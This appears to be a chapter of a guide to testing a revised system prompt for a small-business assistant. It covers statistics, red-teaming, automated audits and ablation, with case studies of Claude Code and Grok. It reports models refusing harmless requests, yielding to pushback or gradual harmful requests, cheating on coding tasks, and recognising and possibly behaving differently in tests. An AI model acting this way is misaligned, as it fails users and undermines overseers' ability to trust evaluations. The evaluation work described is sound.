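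The team's main measure needs no correction because the team chose it in advance. The 11 smaller tests do need one if the team wants to announce which criteria improved. But a correction also makes harm harder to detect, so it is the wrong tool for behaviour that the revision must preserve. Splitting the result by kind of request shows the problem:

| Kind of request | Cases | B wins | A wins | Ties | Net preference | 95% interval |
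|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 100 | 66 | 24 | 10 | +0.42 | +0.25 to +0.59 |
| Sound plan | 60 | 18 | 30 | 12 | −0.20 | −0.42 to +0.02 |
| Unrelated request | 40 | 6 | 6 | 28 | 0.00 | −0.17 to +0.17 |
| **All** | **200** | **90** | **60** | **50** | **+0.15** | **+0.03 to +0.27** |

On sound plans, the exact sign test gives a p-value of about 0.11, but the interval includes a loss of 0.42, almost three times the limit in the plan. A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that florists are safe.

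A non-inferiority, or "no worse than", test requires evidence that the revision is not much worse than the original. The team sets the largest loss it would tolerate, here 0.15, and B passes only if the whole interval lies above −0.15. B fails on sound plans. It also narrowly fails on unrelated requests, although each version won six cases, because 40 cases are too few to rule out a loss of 0.17.

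If the versions were equal and ties stayed as common as they are here, the team would need about 280 sound plans and 105 unrelated requests for an 80% chance of passing each test. It can find both in its logs, where they are much more common than flawed plans. Since the team has already seen the first result, it should judge the new cases by themselves instead of adding them to the old ones until the interval clears the limit. It doesn't need to correct for running several tests, because B has to pass all of them. Adding another test can't make a mistaken release more likely, though it does make a harmless revision more likely to fail.

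B's overall win also depends on the mix of cases. Weighted by the shares of real requests given earlier, the net preference is −0.02, with an interval from −0.14 to +0.10. More than two-thirds of the variance in that estimate comes from the unrelated requests, because 40 cases represent 60% of the customers.

### Recoveries, regressions and churn

A recovery is a case that A handles badly and B handles well, and a regression is the opposite. The net change is the number of recoveries minus the number of regressions, and the churn is their sum, the number of cases whose outcome changed. The earlier table of 200 single replies had 28 recoveries and 12 regressions, so the net change was 16 and the churn was 40.

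Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured churn while GPT-5 automatically revised prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. They used tests of hearsay law, general knowledge, instruction following, competition mathematics and the removal of private details from requests. GPT-5 had up to three rounds to improve each prompt, and the researchers then compared the starting prompt with the final one on unseen cases. These are five of their nine combinations of task and model:

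| Task and model | Cases | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
| Instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |

In five of the nine combinations, churn was at least five times the net change. About a third of GPT-4o-mini's hearsay outcomes changed after the revision, but its score stayed almost the same. The last two rows have the same net change, but only one includes regressions that a developer would want to read.

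The bakery team shouldn't expect the same figures, because the tasks had answer keys or scoring rules, the models were small, and the edits were far larger than one added line. In the first round, GPT-5 changed an average of 4.3 of the five sections in each prompt.

Some churn is also trial noise. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 instruction-following cases, one outcome changed. In a separate run with the same model, ten changed after an edit. Noise therefore probably explains little of the churn there, but they ran the models at temperature zero, and noise can be much larger when replies vary more. At an 80% success rate, two runs of the same prompt would differ on about 64 of the 200 outcomes, based on the 32% chance of disagreement calculated earlier. The team can measure its own noise by running version A twice, counting the changed outcomes and comparing that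 number with the churn between A and B.

Reducing churn doesn't necessarily improve a prompt. In one experiment on the hearsay task, churn on GPT-5's working cases fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per round when it was told which cases its last edit had fixed or broken. But accuracy on unseen cases fell by more than five points whether or not it had that information.

### When every reply has to be good

An average success rate can hide whether a version is reliable. Anthropic uses pass^k for the chance that all k trials of a case succeed. If each trial succeeds 75% of the time, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k trials. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but it's of little use to a baker who signs a lease on the basis of a single reply.

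The team has to calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results across the whole test. Suppose version A gives a good reply 80% of the time on every case, while version B always succeeds on 80% of the cases and never on the rest. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but pass^5 is 33% for A and 80% for B.

B is more consistent, though not necessarily better. If it always fails the cases about missing licences, no owner with that problem will ever get a warning. But a failure that happens every time is much easier to find and fix. The team should therefore report pass^k beside the average and list the cases where B failed all five trials.

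### Reading the cases where the versions differ

Someone who doesn't edit the prompt should now read the transcripts, the full records of the trials, for the cases that one version won. Because these cases are held out, the prompt's developers shouldn't see them, but the reader can describe the kinds of failure without passing on the messages. If the developers need to see the messages, the team should move those cases to the development set and replace them with new ones.

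The reader works with the labels hidden and sees all ten replies to each message. One rude reply out of five may be bad luck, but a common cause is likely if all five are rude. For each case, she first decides whether the grades were right. According to Anthropic, when a capable model fails all of many trials, the test case is more often broken than the model. She then records why the losing version lost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends sorting failures into consistent categories so that evaluators can track them across runs.

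Suppose she reads the 60 cases that A won. In 22 of them B warned about a flaw that wasn't there, and in 13 it was rude. In 9 the grader had rejected a good reply from B, and in the other 16 she can't see any difference that matters. The first two groups give the developers something to fix.

The nine grading errors are more dangerous, because the team may be tempted to correct them without checking B's wins for similar errors. Turning those nine cases into ties raises B's net preference from 0.15 to about 0.20. But if the team also reads B's 90 wins and finds that 13 rest on such errors, correcting both sets brings it down to 0.13.

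## Red-teaming the revised prompt

The 60 cases that version A won exposed two faults in version B, groundless warnings and rudeness. The team had written criteria for both before it ran any tests. But none of the 300 cases includes a user in tears, or one who argues with the assistant for half an hour. A regression suite shows only whether known cases still pass. To find failures that nobody has listed, the team needs red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs on which the model behaves badly.

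Red-teamers choose the messages that seem most likely to cause failures, so their findings are weak evidence of how often customers will meet the same failures. Each finding still shows that a failure can happen, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an "existence proof".

### Predicting what the line could cause

Before sending any test messages, the developers split the new line of the prompt into parts and ask what would happen if the model took each part too far or not far enough.

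| Words in the line | Too far | Not far enough |
|---|---|---|
| "the user's plan" | Criticises a holiday the user mentions in passing | Ignores a second shop because the user calls it a dream |
| "a serious flaw" | Treats an ordinary risk as ruinous | Accepts the user's word that a large debt is small |
| "say so first" | Opens with sales figures when the user has just said that her husband died | Gives the warning first and withdraws it two messages later |

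The middle column has a real precedent. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks while under instructions not to be afraid of giving offence.

The developers then check the new line for conflicts with each of the others. A prompt of 20 lines has 19 such pairs, few enough to read in one sitting. Suppose an older line tells the assistant to leave contract law to a lawyer, and a user's lease contains a personal guarantee. The new line tells the assistant to open with the guarantee and the old one tells it to avoid the subject, so version B might refuse to discuss the lease at all. Zhang and colleagues found thousands of such contradictions or ambiguities when they stress-tested longer specifications.

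### Searching in both directions

A team worried about flattery will tend to look for flattery and may end up with an assistant that is too harsh, so each search for overly yielding replies needs a matching search for overly harsh ones. Similarly, a team that checks whether the assistant complies with harmful requests also needs to check for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless ones. XSTest tests for this by pairing safe requests with unsafe ones of similar structure, while OR-Bench uses harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

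Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used these and two other collections to measure both kinds of error in 21 open models. Four of their results on OR-Bench were:

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave harmful answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

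Across all 21 models the two rates were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Counting only refusals would have made Airavata look like the most cautious of these four, although it gave harmful answers far more often than Llama or Qwen. But this correlation is across different models, and a single edit to one model's prompt may well reduce one error and increase the other, so the bakery team needs both rates for both versions. It should also have people check more of the harmful answers than of the refusals, because Al Hasan and Biswas's two model judges gave similar results on over-refusal but quite different ones on harmful compliance.

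The team can write its own pairs. The assistant should help a user who asks how to lower her payroll tax bill legally, and decline to help one who wants to keep wages off the books. It should treat "How do I kill off my worst-selling cake?" as harmless. Some of these requests should come at the end of a longer conversation, since a model may handle them differently there. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives the example of a language lesson in which a model follows several instructions and then refuses a harmless one.

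### Long and emotional conversations

The new line covers the start of a reply but not what to do when the user objects. Suppose the baker says the second shop was her late mother's idea, and the assistant running version B points out that her figures cover only December. She answers that everyone has been so negative and that she had hoped for some support. She has given no new facts, so a good reply is kind and keeps the warning. In a second conversation, she instead answers with eleven months of strong sales, and a good reply drops the warning. The team needs both conversations because an assistant that never changed its mind would pass the first.

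In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied automated audits, in which one model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. When they made the simulated conversations more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 tended to drop their assessment and agree with a sympathetic user who pushed back just once. Sonnet 4.6 also went along with harmful requests that arrived gradually, inside routine work or after some friendly conversation, even though it had often noticed the problem in its reasoning. It refused when users in the ordinary audits asked for the same harm openly.

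Long conversations deserve a separate search for failures. A red-teamer might mention the lease in her opening message, spend twenty messages on invoices and balloons, and then ask the assistant to draft her acceptance to the landlord. The flaw is still in the conversation, but more than twenty messages back.

### Who searches, and what they write down

People and models should search for failures separately, at least at first, because a person who has read the model's findings will tend to look in the same places. Someone who has run a shop may remember what she hated hearing from her bank, and a model can produce hundreds of variations in an afternoon.

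A model finds more of a prompt's failures when it has something specific to work from. In simulations by Lee and Kahng, moderators with fixed rules judged a moderation prompt's decisions. When a model was asked to write typical comments, the prompt got 3% of them wrong. When the model was asked for comments that would make the prompt fail, the prompt got 50% wrong. Lee and Kahng's method, which uses the current prompt to look for ambiguous cases, raised this to 64%. Its cases also covered more of the areas where reasonable policies differ.

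Separate searches also give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose the people find 12 kinds and the model finds 15, with 6 in common. (All the figures about the bakery team's red-teaming are invented.) The people found 6 of the model's 15, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the kinds that exist, there are about 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. The two searches together found 21, which leaves about 9 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a later catch. The estimate is probably too low, because failures that are easy for people to find are often easy for a model too, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance.

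Each searcher logs the hours spent, the messages sent, the number of replies sampled per message, the model and its settings, and what counted as a failure. The log includes searches that found nothing. Without it, readers can't tell whether "we found only three problems" reflects a week of searching or an hour.

### When counts can be compared

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of their goals for which they obtained a bad reply. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some published rates could not support a comparison. In one study, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of goals and an established one on 31%. But the new method had 392 attempts at each goal, and the study counted the goal as achieved if the most promising reply was bad. The established method had one final attempt. If a model gives a bad reply just 1% of the time, the probability of at least one bad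 reply in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to Llama 2 7B. They drew 50 replies to each request at a high temperature and got at least one bad reply for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge. Much of an attack's apparent effectiveness, or a model's apparent weakness, can come from the number of tries.

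The bakery team could easily make this mistake if a developer who is nervous about the new line keeps pressing "regenerate" on version B. If both versions give a bad reply to a certain message 2% of the time, one try on version A has a 2% chance of producing a bad reply, while 50 tries on version B have a 64% chance of producing at least one, so the developer is likely to find more wrong with B.

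A failure also has to mean the same thing for both versions. Imagine 100 conversations about flawed plans in which the user objects to any warning. Version A warns 40 users and then withdraws 10 of the warnings. Version B warns 80 and withdraws 35. If the team counts users who leave with the warning still standing, B is better, by 45 to 30. If the team counts withdrawn warnings, B looks worse, by 35 to 10, but a version that never warned anyone would get a perfect score on that measure.

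Even a shared definition isn't enough if the judge applies it unevenly, as the earlier correction for judge errors showed. The test messages can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published test and found only one where complying would clearly break the provider's policy. An accountant should therefore confirm each of the bakery team's findings, without knowing which prompt version produced it, before the team counts it.

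### Replaying old attacks

Rerunning version A's red-team messages on version B helps check whether old faults remain, but it biases the comparison in B's favour. The red-teamers kept those messages because they broke A, and had shaped many of them around A's particular weaknesses. They weren't looking for the weaknesses specific to B. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) likewise argue that testing defences against a fixed set of attacks is a flawed way to judge robustness, and that attackers must be free to adapt.

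A fairer test is to red-team each version afresh with the same number of messages. Suppose red-teamers write 400 messages against A and 400 against B, and sample one reply to each. They find 21 failures in A and 26 in B. They then send the 47 messages that produced those failures to both versions, again sampling one reply to each.

| Messages found by searching | Number | Fail again on A | Fail again on B |
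|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 21 | 14 | 6 |
| Version B | 26 | 5 | 17 |

Version B seems to have removed more than half of the failures on the messages that broke A, but version A looks far better on the messages that broke B. Each version does well against attacks designed for the other, so a team that ran only one row would favour the version its messages weren't designed to attack. The equal searches found 21 and 26 failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the failures may also be the same fault in different words, so the team should report the kinds of failure as well as the total.

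The order of the searches matters too, because somebody who spends the morning on A will be better at red-teaming by the afternoon. Half the searchers should start with B, and nobody should know which version is which.

### Automated auditing tools

Software can now carry out much of this search. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a short text called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user over several turns and simulates any software the assistant tries to operate, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seed instructions, each run by two auditors and scored by three judges, which gives 1,086 sets of scores per model. The scores measure traits such as deception of the user and cooperation with misuse. They are useful mainly for comparison, because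 their absolute level depends on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the trait. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that it stays independent of any AI company.

Petri helps a team discover behaviours, and its companion Bloom can then measure one of them in depth. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a developer describes the behaviour in plain language, and the tool generates scenarios and a 1-to-10 scoring rubric. It also comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The bakery team might use Petri to discover that the assistant takes back its warnings under version B, then use Bloom to measure how often that happens. An auditor normally writes the system prompt for each scenario, so the team would have to substitute its own two versions, word for word.

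Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar use in *Bloom*. They wrote ten system prompts that each gave Claude a quirk, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, and compared the model with and without each prompt in 50 conversations. The judge and the model running the conversations could not see the prompt that caused the quirk. Bloom distinguished the model with the prompt from the model without it for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the model showed just as often without the prompt. This is encouraging, but the prompts were designed to produce a noticeable quirk, and one line about serious flaws may have a subtler effect.

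To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, compared with 0.75 for the next best model. The researchers acknowledge that these two judges had an advantage, because the judge's instructions had been refined by studying those models' mistakes. The sample also had only three or four transcripts for each of 12 behaviours, too few to show how well the judge handles any one of them. For Petri, Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts that a judge had flagged because the model seemed to suspect a test. A judge that scored one quality per call matched the labels better than Petri's default, which scores every quality at once. The bakery team would still need to label its own transcripts from both versions of the prompt.

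The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. The quirk of growing enthusiasm raised the score by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but by only one when GPT-5 did. In a separate test of whether models favour themselves, changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed the ranking of several tested models. The team should therefore use the same auditor and settings for A and B. It should also repeat the whole audit a few times, because the auditor adapts to each reply and the conversations differ between runs. If the team needs A and B to receive identical inputs, Bloom can send fixed single messages instead.

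### When the model recognises a test

A model may detect that a conversation is a test and behave differently because of it. Some models mention this in their reasoning, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have detected the test. Researchers therefore also show the model an audit transcript beside a real one and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, and it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell the two apart.

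Ahlqvist and colleagues found that, when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to spot ordinary Petri audits 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. They then had the auditor draft several versions of each message, revise them after criticism from a copy of the model under test, and send the most realistic one. The failure rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%, so the models could still usually spot the audit. Recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, so they treat detection when asked as closer to an upper bound on awareness and spontaneous remarks as a lower bound.

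It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to 35 open models with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. That rate fell to 13.2% when the message said a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real, so the prospect of being graded does not fully explain the drop. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Keyword-based scoring detected only one significant effect in 140 comparisons, while a model judge detected 21.

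More realistic audits have also had mixed effects. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated on their programming tasks about as often as before. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, realism raised the score for worrying behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and lowered it in GPT-5.5. The realistic audits were also subtler and longer, so the change can't be attributed only to how often the models recognised the tests.

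For a comparison of prompts, the danger is that recognition affects the two versions differently. Let r be the share of conversations that the model recognises as tests, t its failure rate in those, and u its failure rate in the rest. The team observes

failure rate = r·t + (1 − r)·u

Suppose the true failure rates with real customers are 10% for version A and 20% for version B, and that both fall to 2% when the model recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests under either version, the team observes failure rates of 6% for A and 11% for B. The gap is smaller, but A still looks better. Now suppose the new line makes the model more alert to suspiciously bad plans, so that it recognises 90% of the tests under B. B's observed rate falls to 3.8%, below A's 6%, so the worse version appears better.

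The team can look for this by comparing how often the model mentions a test under each version, and by calculating a realism win rate for each. It can also remove obvious clues by writing messages like those of real customers, who misspell things, leave out the rent and change the subject. The assistant should run with its complete system prompt and the tools it has in the product. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does this for programming agents by auditing them inside the software that customers use, but a team with a different kind of product has to build the equivalent. Some clues, such as a disastrous plan, have to stay because they are what the test is about. When Anthropic made its Petri scenarios less obvious, some models overlooked the temptation, so a lower failure rate may only mean that the test has become too subtle.

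### From one finding to a family of cases

Suppose a red-teamer finds that version B withdrew its warning after the baker mentioned her late mother. The quickest fix is to add a line to the prompt telling the model not to withdraw warnings when a user mentions a dead parent. That would fix this conversation but perhaps no others, because nobody yet knows which part of it caused the failure.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of messages instead of single messages. A category is a list of attributes, such as "asks about a red object" and "contains a spelling mistake", and it matters more than one odd message because future users are likely to write something that fits it. One of their methods collects the messages that produced the worst replies and has a model describe what they have in common. It then tries new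 messages with only some of those attributes to find which ones are responsible. When asked for ten brief business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested crimes such as insurance fraud. An ordinary small-business customer might well send such a request. Using 102,400 messages each, both of their methods found categories that drew worse replies than those found by random sampling with the same number of messages.

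The bakery team can do the same on a small scale. The conversation had four attributes: the user was grieving her mother, she had already paid a deposit, she objected without giving new facts, and she did so late in the conversation. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, so ten conversations per combination come to 160. If the assistant backs down under version B in 46 of the 80 conversations with an objection and 3 of the 80 without one, and the other attributes make little difference, the objection is the problem and the user's grief was incidental.

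The team then writes perhaps a dozen cases based on that explanation, varying the business, the flaw and the tone of voice. In some, the user objects, angrily or politely, and the assistant should stand by its warning. In others, the user supplies a fact that resolves the concern, and the assistant should withdraw the warning. Lee and Kahng observe that red-teaming findings are rarely added to a lasting set of tests, so the team adds these cases to its development set straight away. Someone who doesn't edit the prompt writes a few more for the held-out set, using the description of the fault but not the original conversation.

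Both versions should run on the whole family of test cases before anyone edits the prompt again. If version A lets just as many users leave without a warning still in place, the search for B's failures has uncovered a fault that predates the revision, and going back to A wouldn't fix it.

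## Finding which line of the prompt caused a change

Version A is version B with one line taken out, so the team already knows that the line about serious flaws has an effect. On the flawed plans in the development set, 2% of A's replies were rude, compared with 40% of B's. But the prompt has 29 other lines, and the new line may do no harm without one of them. (All the figures about the bakery team's prompt are invented.)

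The team can run an ablation, which means removing one part of the prompt and rerunning the tests to see what that part does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that everything else, including the test procedure, has to stay fixed. The team first runs the full prompt three times on each of the 100 development cases, then deletes line 1 and runs the same cases three more times. The line's effect on a criterion is the full prompt's success rate minus the success rate without the line. The team then puts line 1 back, deletes line 2, and repeats the process for each remaining line.

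Testing 30 lines on 100 cases, with three trials each, produces 9,000 outputs, plus 300 for the full prompt. Grading these takes 37,200 verdicts, which would cost between about $37 and $560 at the prices Soumik found for model judges.

You can't reliably tell which line of a prompt caused a change just by reading it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asked a model to do a calculation about workers' productivity, convert the answer to different units, and report a smaller number than it had calculated. Removing the unit conversion changed all five answers. Removing the instruction to report a smaller number changed none of them because the model had been ignoring it, even though that instruction looks the most likely to spoil the answer.

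### Lines that act together

Without the unit conversion, one of the five replies did report a smaller number. One reply is only weak evidence of what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one line can depend on which other lines are present.

Suppose the bakery prompt has an older line that reads "Get to the point". It also has two lines about the law, "Leave contract law to a lawyer" and "Do not give legal advice". The developers try each pair in all four combinations:

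| Lines present | Rude replies (flaw line, then "Get to the point") | Lease questions referred to a lawyer (the two legal lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 95% |
| First only | 3% | 94% |
| Second only | 2% | 95% |
| Neither | 2% | 30% |

Removing either line of the first pair stops the rudeness. One-at-a-time ablation therefore attributes 38 points of rudeness to the flaw line and 37 to "Get to the point", although there are only 38 points to explain. Developers who test only their newest line will probably delete it and lose its warnings, when they could have deleted the older one. In the second pair, removing either line changes almost nothing, so both look useless, but removing both makes the assistant interpret leases.

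The size of an interaction is

both − first only − second only + neither

which is 0 when the two effects simply add up. Here it is 37 points for the first pair and −64 for the second.

The developers could instead add each line on its own to a bare prompt, but they would make the opposite mistakes. Neither line of the first pair would cause rudeness, and each line of the second would look indispensable. Removing lines is better for learning what the current prompt can do without, while adding them better shows what a line can achieve by itself. A line that gives different results in the two tests probably interacts with another.

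Redundant lines like the second pair may be common in long prompts. *Beyond Recall* (2026) took 16 cases in which a behavioural specification had greatly improved a model's score, and removed the sentence that seemed responsible. This had no clear effect, perhaps because other sentences described the same behaviour. The researchers also filled the gap with neutral text of equal length, a useful precaution because deleting a line shortens the prompt as well as removing the instruction.

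*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested for conflicts between all 231 pairs of 22 instructions that a program could check. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the rest, about 12% failed together significantly more often than the separate success rates predicted. For example, a response could include both exactly five bullet points and a section of assumptions, but a model never produced both. The 12% is uncertain, since the paper's own 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6% and the count depends on the significance rule. Even at the lower end, a prompt with 30 lines (435 pairs) would have about 20 conflicts if its lines resembled these strict rules about format and wording. Lines about tone and judgment may conflict less sharply, and their conflicts would be harder to check.

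### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination. Testing two lines takes four prompts, five lines takes 32, and 30 lines takes more than a billion, so the developers have to group their lines first. *ODRA* (2026), a study of simulated therapy sessions, removed whole blocks of its prompts in turn, such as the prohibitions or the examples. The bakery team might sort its 30 lines into five blocks of six: purpose, tone, advice, legal limits and format.

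A factorial design can also use only half of the 32 combinations, keeping the prompts that contain one, three or five blocks. Each block then appears in eight of the 16 prompts. With 100 cases and one trial per case, this produces 1,600 outputs, and the estimate for each block compares 800 outputs with 800. Removing the five blocks one at a time, with three trials per case, would take 1,800 outputs and compare only 300 with 300 for each block. The factorial design is more efficient because every output contributes to all five estimates.

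Testing only some of the combinations causes aliasing, which means that some effects become impossible to tell apart. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) accepted this limitation when it tested five changes to the design of small language models in 16 of 32 combinations. The bakery team would be unable to distinguish rudeness caused jointly by the tone and advice blocks from rudeness caused jointly by the other three. Experimenters usually assume that three-way effects are small, which is plausible for prompts but unproven. The averages also come partly from prompts with most of their blocks missing, which no customer will use, so any conclusion needs a final check on the complete prompt.

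Designs that need fewer runs can screen many lines at once. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) tested 15 optional instructions for solving mathematics problems, using three at a time, which allows 455 combinations. Each of their designs ran 21 of these on 200 problems with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The results from several designs indicated that telling the model to set up equations, or to arrange the information in a table, lowered its accuracy.

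They then combined the three instructions that looked worst in each design and tried them on new problems. Accuracy fell by four to seven points for eight of the nine designs. The instructions that looked best had a much smaller effect, and the most successful set of three raised accuracy by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without any of these instructions, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. A mature system prompt is probably in a similar position, so its developers can expect to find harmful lines more easily than helpful ones.

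The same approach works for alternative wordings. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) lets each position in the prompt hold one of several texts, then uses regression to estimate the effect of each text. The bakery team could compare "say so first", "say so" and "say so kindly" while also varying the other blocks.

### False alarms and missed effects

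Grouping also reduces the number of outputs that ordinary ablation needs. The team can remove each of the five blocks in turn, then each of the six lines in the block that mattered. Including the full prompt, that takes 12 prompts and 3,600 outputs instead of 9,300. Grouping helps more with a long prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines in the prompt of Anthropic's programming tool, and removing each in turn would take 50,700 outputs at the same rate. But grouping may miss two lines in a block whose effects cancel out, for instance if one lengthens the replies and the other shortens them.

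If none of the 30 lines had an effect, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag one or two of them on average. All 30 comparisons also share one baseline, so if the full prompt scores well by chance, every line will look useful. A standard remedy is to run the baseline about √30, or 5.5, times as often as each other prompt, which here means about 16 trials per case. The team should then retest any flagged lines with new trials and apply the corrections for multiple tests described earlier.

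Missed effects are probably a bigger problem. With the values Miller used to illustrate the variance formula, a test with 100 cases and three trials has an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, so it will usually miss the effect of a line that adds three points to the score.

### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic ran into a small effect of this kind with the length limit described earlier, which capped Claude Code's final replies at 100 words unless the task required more, and the text between tool calls at 25 words. The company added the limit because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. After weeks of tests without a regression, it released the limit with the model on 16 April 2026.

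Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, partly because of two other changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug in the second change kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic had dealt with both by 10 April, so the length limit can't explain the earlier complaints.

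During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the length limit on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the original tests were too narrow, and evidently they were, since a wider set found a drop they had missed. But a wider set might not have caught the problem before release. Anthropic was looking for a fault after users had complained, and its account doesn't give the number of evaluations or their margins of error. With enough evaluations, one will drop 3% by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the drop, but the two results aren't fully independent if both models answered the same questions.

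Running a wider range of evaluations also doesn't help if each one is too small. If the drop was three percentage points, then by Miller's illustrative values a test with three trials per case would need about 1,900 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it. The limit also caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which Anthropic doesn't identify, so a suite covering every kind of programming task could still have missed the harm if the company had tested the line before making those changes.

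Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It also promises a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable. It has built tools for reviewing prompt changes and added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for its coding agent, to ensure that a change meant for one model applies only to that model. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that a designated owner must approve every edit to the prompt. When he asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit had improved the product, Cat Wu of Anthropic answered, "We don't have complete confidence".

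### The Grok incident

Ablation can also help find the cause of an emergency. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

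xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to the company, these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

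The explanation is plausible, but the statement gives no figures for how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line, and doesn't specify whether one line was enough to cause them. Engadget also notes that users hadn't prompted some of the Nazi references, which fits poorly with the idea that Grok was echoing users.

The posts may have had a different cause. PolitiFact points out that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the posts to that edit. It describes how the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, while a business version without those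 prompts answered much more neutrally.

That is good evidence that the prompts affected Grok's politics, but weaker evidence about the antisemitic posts, because the reporters compared whole prompts and asked survey questions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and argues that the trouble began with Musk's efforts to give the model his own politics.

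The deliberate edit and the accidental one may also have interacted. Testing this would require running four prompts many times on the threads where Grok had misbehaved: one with both sets of instructions, one with only the deliberate set, one with only the accidental set, and one with neither. xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July, but this was a poor experiment because the company had by then also removed the outdated code and reworked the rest of the system.

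### When the model changes

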